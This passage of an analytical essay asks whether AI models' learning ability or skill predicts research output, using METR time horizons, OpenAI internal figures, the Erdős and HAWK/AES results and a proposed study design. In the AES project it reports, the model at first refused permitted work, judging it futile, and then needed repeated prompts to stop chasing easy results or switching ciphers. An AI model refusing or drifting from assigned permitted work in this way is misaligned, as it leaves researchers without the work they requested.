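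Failed runs show more directly how well a model learns while it works. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) classified 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of its failures, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did so in only 2. Noticing that an action has failed is a very basic kind of learning, and the newer model was much better at it. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. o1's failures also came on harder tasks, so the two sets aren't fully comparable.

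In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that leading models now usually match or beat the skilled people tested on its coding and optimization tasks. On a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours at a 50 percent success rate. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

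An agent that finishes a long task must use the results of early steps in later ones, so a long horizon requires some learning within the task. But a model that already knew more would also have a longer horizon, so the measure doesn't separate learning from prior knowledge.

### Maintainers and contractors

Kwa and colleagues also measured how much familiarity with a codebase speeds up work. They timed people fixing a small set of issues in METR's own software, and contractors who were new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

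The AI agents did worse on these issues than we would expect from how long the maintainers took, but about as well as we would expect from how long the contractors took, who were competent newcomers.

This is good evidence for premise 4, because the contractors presumably spent much of their extra time learning things the maintainers already knew. But the maintainers may also have been faster because they were better programmers or because the issues suited them.

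The comparison also doesn't show how long a newcomer needs to catch up. If a typical contractor worked at a maintainer's speed after a week, learning ability would hardly affect a year-long project, since even someone who learned half as fast would need only two weeks. If catching up took a year, a fast learner would have a large advantage throughout the project. A model can catch up faster in part by reading a large codebase into its context window in minutes, but it can't learn this way what the maintainers never wrote down.

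Real work differs from a test in other ways besides missing background. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. They had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information unprompted. But scores on the messier and tidier tasks rose at similar rates over time, so newer models were getting better at messy work even though they had no way to learn from one task to the next.

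### What happens inside OpenAI

Results from real research are less impressive than those from METR's tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers work that the company's researchers hand to agents:

| Estimated time for a person | Completed without human help, March 2026 | Completed without human help, October 2026 |
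| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

We can turn these percentages into a rough time horizon with the equation that Kwa and colleagues use. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* is the horizon, the probability of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*),

where *β* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. If we treat the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the October figures give a horizon of about 2.2 hours, with *β* at 0.66. The March figures give about 50 minutes. The horizon on real work has therefore been growing quickly, but it is only about a twelfth of the 27 hours that METR reports.

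Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at a success rate of 80 percent. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for comparable models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that charts based on METR's measure badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

Some of the gap may arise because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while OpenAI's estimates presumably describe people who know its systems. If insiders work 5 to 18 times as fast as newcomers, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take an insider 1.5 to 5.4 hours, a range that includes 2.2 hours. The match may be a coincidence, since the ratio comes from a few issues at another organisation and the models and tasks also differ. Still, the benchmark could measure the models' skill accurately, and the agents could still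 fail at OpenAI because they lack its researchers' knowledge.

The low value of *β* fits this explanation. On the same curve, agents would fail one time in five at tasks that take a person only about 16 minutes. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but Naam's figures imply a similar time, about 12 minutes. If length were the main obstacle, agents should almost always succeed at such short tasks. Missing background knowledge can cause failure on a short task as easily as on a long one. For example, a researcher can change one setting in five minutes because they remember why the last run crashed.

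Another possible reason is that a researcher may ask for something impossible, whereas most benchmark tasks have known solutions. Success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI estimates that agents succeed 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI could test premise 4 by sorting these interventions into those that supply missing knowledge ("we tried that in May"), those that supply judgement ("this isn't worth doing"), and those that correct a lapse in ordinary skill ("your loop never ends"). If most are of the last kind, a more skilled model would need less help even if it were no better at learning.

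### Judgement without quick feedback

Kahn also reports that people at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning is a very small share of the work they delegate to models. They may keep this work because the models do it badly or because they want to stay in control, so the division of labour alone is weak evidence about the models' ability.

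METR tested judgement more directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one task in which models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Designing an evaluation that METR would use requires knowing what METR has already tried and what it still needs to find out. A person in their first week there might also fail, so a fair comparison would give new researchers the same assignment. Claude Opus 5.5 now reaches what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That improvement came from training new models rather than from letting one model practise at METR, so part of what looks like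 judgement gained on the job may be a skill that developers can train in advance.

Learning ability may also matter less than expected in the work that depends most on judgement, such as choosing a research direction. If it takes two years to find out whether a direction was a good choice, a scientist gets about 20 such lessons in a 40-year career, and even a very efficient learner can't learn much from 20 noisy results. Scientists acquire much of their judgement from supervisors and colleagues, who pass on what they learned from earlier projects. A model that has read about thousands of projects may start with more of this second-hand experience than any person, although published papers mostly leave out the failures.

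### Discoveries by models with fixed weights

The strongest evidence against premise 4 is the research that models have already done without changing their weights. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number can't grow much faster than *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this. The mathematician Will Sawin refined its construction to give at least *n*^1.014 such pairs for infinitely many values of *n*. OpenAI (2026) says that the model was general-purpose, and that nobody had trained it for this problem or built a special harness to search for proofs.

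The proof applies deep tools from algebraic number theory to an elementary question about distances. Number theorists knew these tools well but were surprised that they were relevant to this problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck as saying that the model didn't invent anything fundamentally new. Several experts OpenAI consulted thought that proving Erdős's conjecture, had it been true, would have required more new ideas than the counterexample did.

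To find this proof, a geometer would probably have had to spend years learning number theory, which is consistent with premise 4. The model had already learned the number theory. The same project can therefore require a lot of learning from a person and very little from a model. Premise 4 is about the gap between what a project requires and what the researcher knows, and that gap shrinks as the researcher learns more.

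The second discovery involved more learning during the work. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduces the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

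Earlier research had proved that a hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find such a symmetry in HAWK. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and exchanged messages. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and the two discussed it until they agreed. The project therefore required knowledge that no one had at the start, and the copies acquired it with their weights unchanged. The person supervising them was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas.

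In a companion project, the same model improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. It wrote about a billion tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window a thousand times. The agents kept the project going by writing reports for later agents. The session that produced the central idea began with a review of earlier agents' findings.

People supplied some judgement here too. At first the model refused to try, on the grounds that experts had studied AES too thoroughly for anyone to improve the attacks. A researcher told it to look for new ideas, and over the next three days sent three more messages to stop it from looking for easy results or switching to another cipher. None of the messages contained any cryptography, but the model worked on a solvable problem only after someone insisted, so it cannot yet reliably judge what is worth attempting.

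These examples are selected successes. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems and reported the most impressive solution. Anthropic describes the two attacks as its strongest so far. To estimate how often models succeed at research, we would also need to know how many attempts failed.

Both projects also gave the models a way to check their work. Whether a step in a proof is valid doesn't depend on who checks it, and Anthropic could run the attack on HAWK in full. The AES attack is far too slow to run, so two researchers spent nearly a month confirming an idea that had taken the model a week. In many fields even that kind of checking isn't possible. Someone deciding which of five training methods to develop further may not know for a year whether the choice was right. The cryptographic results show that models can learn over days when they can test their ideas, but they are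 little evidence about projects where no test is available.

### Forecasting a researcher who will soon have a successor

A university expects to train a doctoral student for years, so it needs an admissions score that predicts how the student will perform years later. A company that uses an AI model will usually replace it within months. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and that of Opus 4.6 at about 12.

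The best predictor of the newer model's performance may have been its developer's earlier progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, a horizon of 320. At that rate Anthropic's horizon was doubling every 3.7 months, so a model released two and a half months later should have reached

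320 · 2^(2.5 / 3.7) ≈ 510 minutes,

or eight and a half hours. The forecast requires no information about how well either model learns, because it uses the slope of the developer's learning curve. It was fairly close, though this is a weak test. Cotra gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which would have included many other forecasts.

Long horizons are uncertain partly because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the same proportional increase in human time doesn't always add the same difficulty for models. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A developer's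 progress can look faster or slower depending on which part of the scale its models have reached.

The rate can also change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the figure. If the figure is right, models do improve through their own work, but the improvement appears in the successors they help build.

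Replacing a model with a newer one can make up for a great deal of missing learning. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, which is similar in size to the 5-to-18-fold advantage of METR's maintainers over its contractors. But greater capability and familiarity with a project don't substitute for each other. A new model may program far better than the old one but still lack the information that a colleague's experiment failed in March, unless someone recorded it where the model can find it. A research group that changes models every few months therefore depends on its records to give each more capable model the project knowledge an insider would have.

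A child's SAT score is used to predict what the adult will do after decades of learning. Because models are soon replaced, a model's score only needs to be used to predict its work over the next few months. That is easier, so the score could be informative even if it contained no information about learning. For a forecast several years ahead, a series of scores from the same developer's models is much more useful than one model's score.

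### The missing study

To find out whether learning ability or skill is the better predictor, researchers would test many models on both and then measure the research each one produces. They could test skill with separate problems that give no feedback, and learning ability with unfamiliar games or the gain from experience on linked tasks. The research should consist of projects lasting weeks, in codebases or laboratories that the models haven't seen. Experts would judge the results without knowing which model produced them, and at least some projects should have no answer that a computer can check. Every model would need the same harness, budget and amount of human help.

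Unlike its human equivalent, such a study wouldn't require a 25-year wait for careers to unfold. Frozen models don't change, so researchers could run the projects at any time, provided the models were still available.

The results published by ARC Prize show what the data might look like. If ARC-AGI-1 stands for skill at fixed puzzles and ARC-AGI-3 for learning in unfamiliar games, several smaller and cheaper models are close to the best on the first test and far behind on the second:

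| Model | Released in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 99.09% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 98.5% | 35.00% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | October | 94.5% | 5.81% |
| Grok 4.7 | September | 90.2% | 10.05% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 89.0% | 2.82% |
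| Muse Spark Open | October | 89.0% | 0.42% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash matches GPT-6 on ARC-AGI-1 but scores only about a third as high on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 is 4 percentage points behind GPT-6 on ARC-AGI-1 and 94 behind on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in harness could explain some of this, but ARC-AGI-1 clearly doesn't show how far apart models are in unfamiliar games.

Models that are better at fixed puzzles are usually also better at learning new games. ARC Prize lists 19 models with scores on both kinds of test, and the correlation between their ranks on the two is 0.91. The correlation is probably high because developers with more money and better methods improve both abilities at once.

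A correlation this high makes it very hard to tell which measure is the better predictor. Suppose a study of 26 models, the number that Fithian analysed, finds that skill has a correlation of 0.60 with research output and learning a correlation of 0.65. Suppose the correlation between the two measures is 0.90. As in the earlier calculation for graduate students, the path coefficient for learning among models of equal skill is

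(0.65 − 0.90 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.90²) ≈ 0.58,

and the coefficient for skill among models that learn equally well is

(0.60 − 0.90 × 0.65) / (1 − 0.90²) ≈ 0.08.

Learning's large apparent advantage over skill depends on a difference of 0.05 between their correlations with research output. With 26 models, chance typically moves each correlation by about 0.13, more than twice that difference. If the two correlations were swapped, the coefficients would be too, and skill would seem far more important. The margin of error for the coefficient of 0.58 is about 0.75 in either direction, and reducing it to 0.2 would take roughly 300 independent models.

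There aren't 300 independent models. Suppose the 26 come from five developers, and the correlation between models from the same developer is 0.7. By a standard correction for related cases, they carry about as much information as

26 / (1 + 4.2 × 0.7) ≈ 7

unrelated ones. Researchers could add hundreds of open-weight models, as Ilić and Gignac did when they looked for a general factor. But many of those would be variants of a few originals, and most would be too weak to produce any research worth measuring. If the study included only models that companies actually use for research, range restriction would reduce the correlations, as it does among admitted graduate students.

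Researchers could reduce the overlap by comparing models that score the same on one measure but very differently on the other. For example, Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 tied on ARC-AGI-1, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 did far better on ARC-AGI-3. If learning ability matters for research, Claude Sonnet 5.5 should also do much better on a long project in an unfamiliar codebase. A few dozen such pairs would be more informative than hundreds of models whose scores rise together. The models in each pair would still differ in other ways, though, including size and training data.

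An experiment could avoid that problem by testing the same model with and without its past experience, as Qin and colleagues did on half-hour problems, but using research projects that last weeks. This would show how much learning contributes to one model's research. It would not show whether the models with the highest scores on a learning test benefit most from experience, which a developer choosing among models would need to know.
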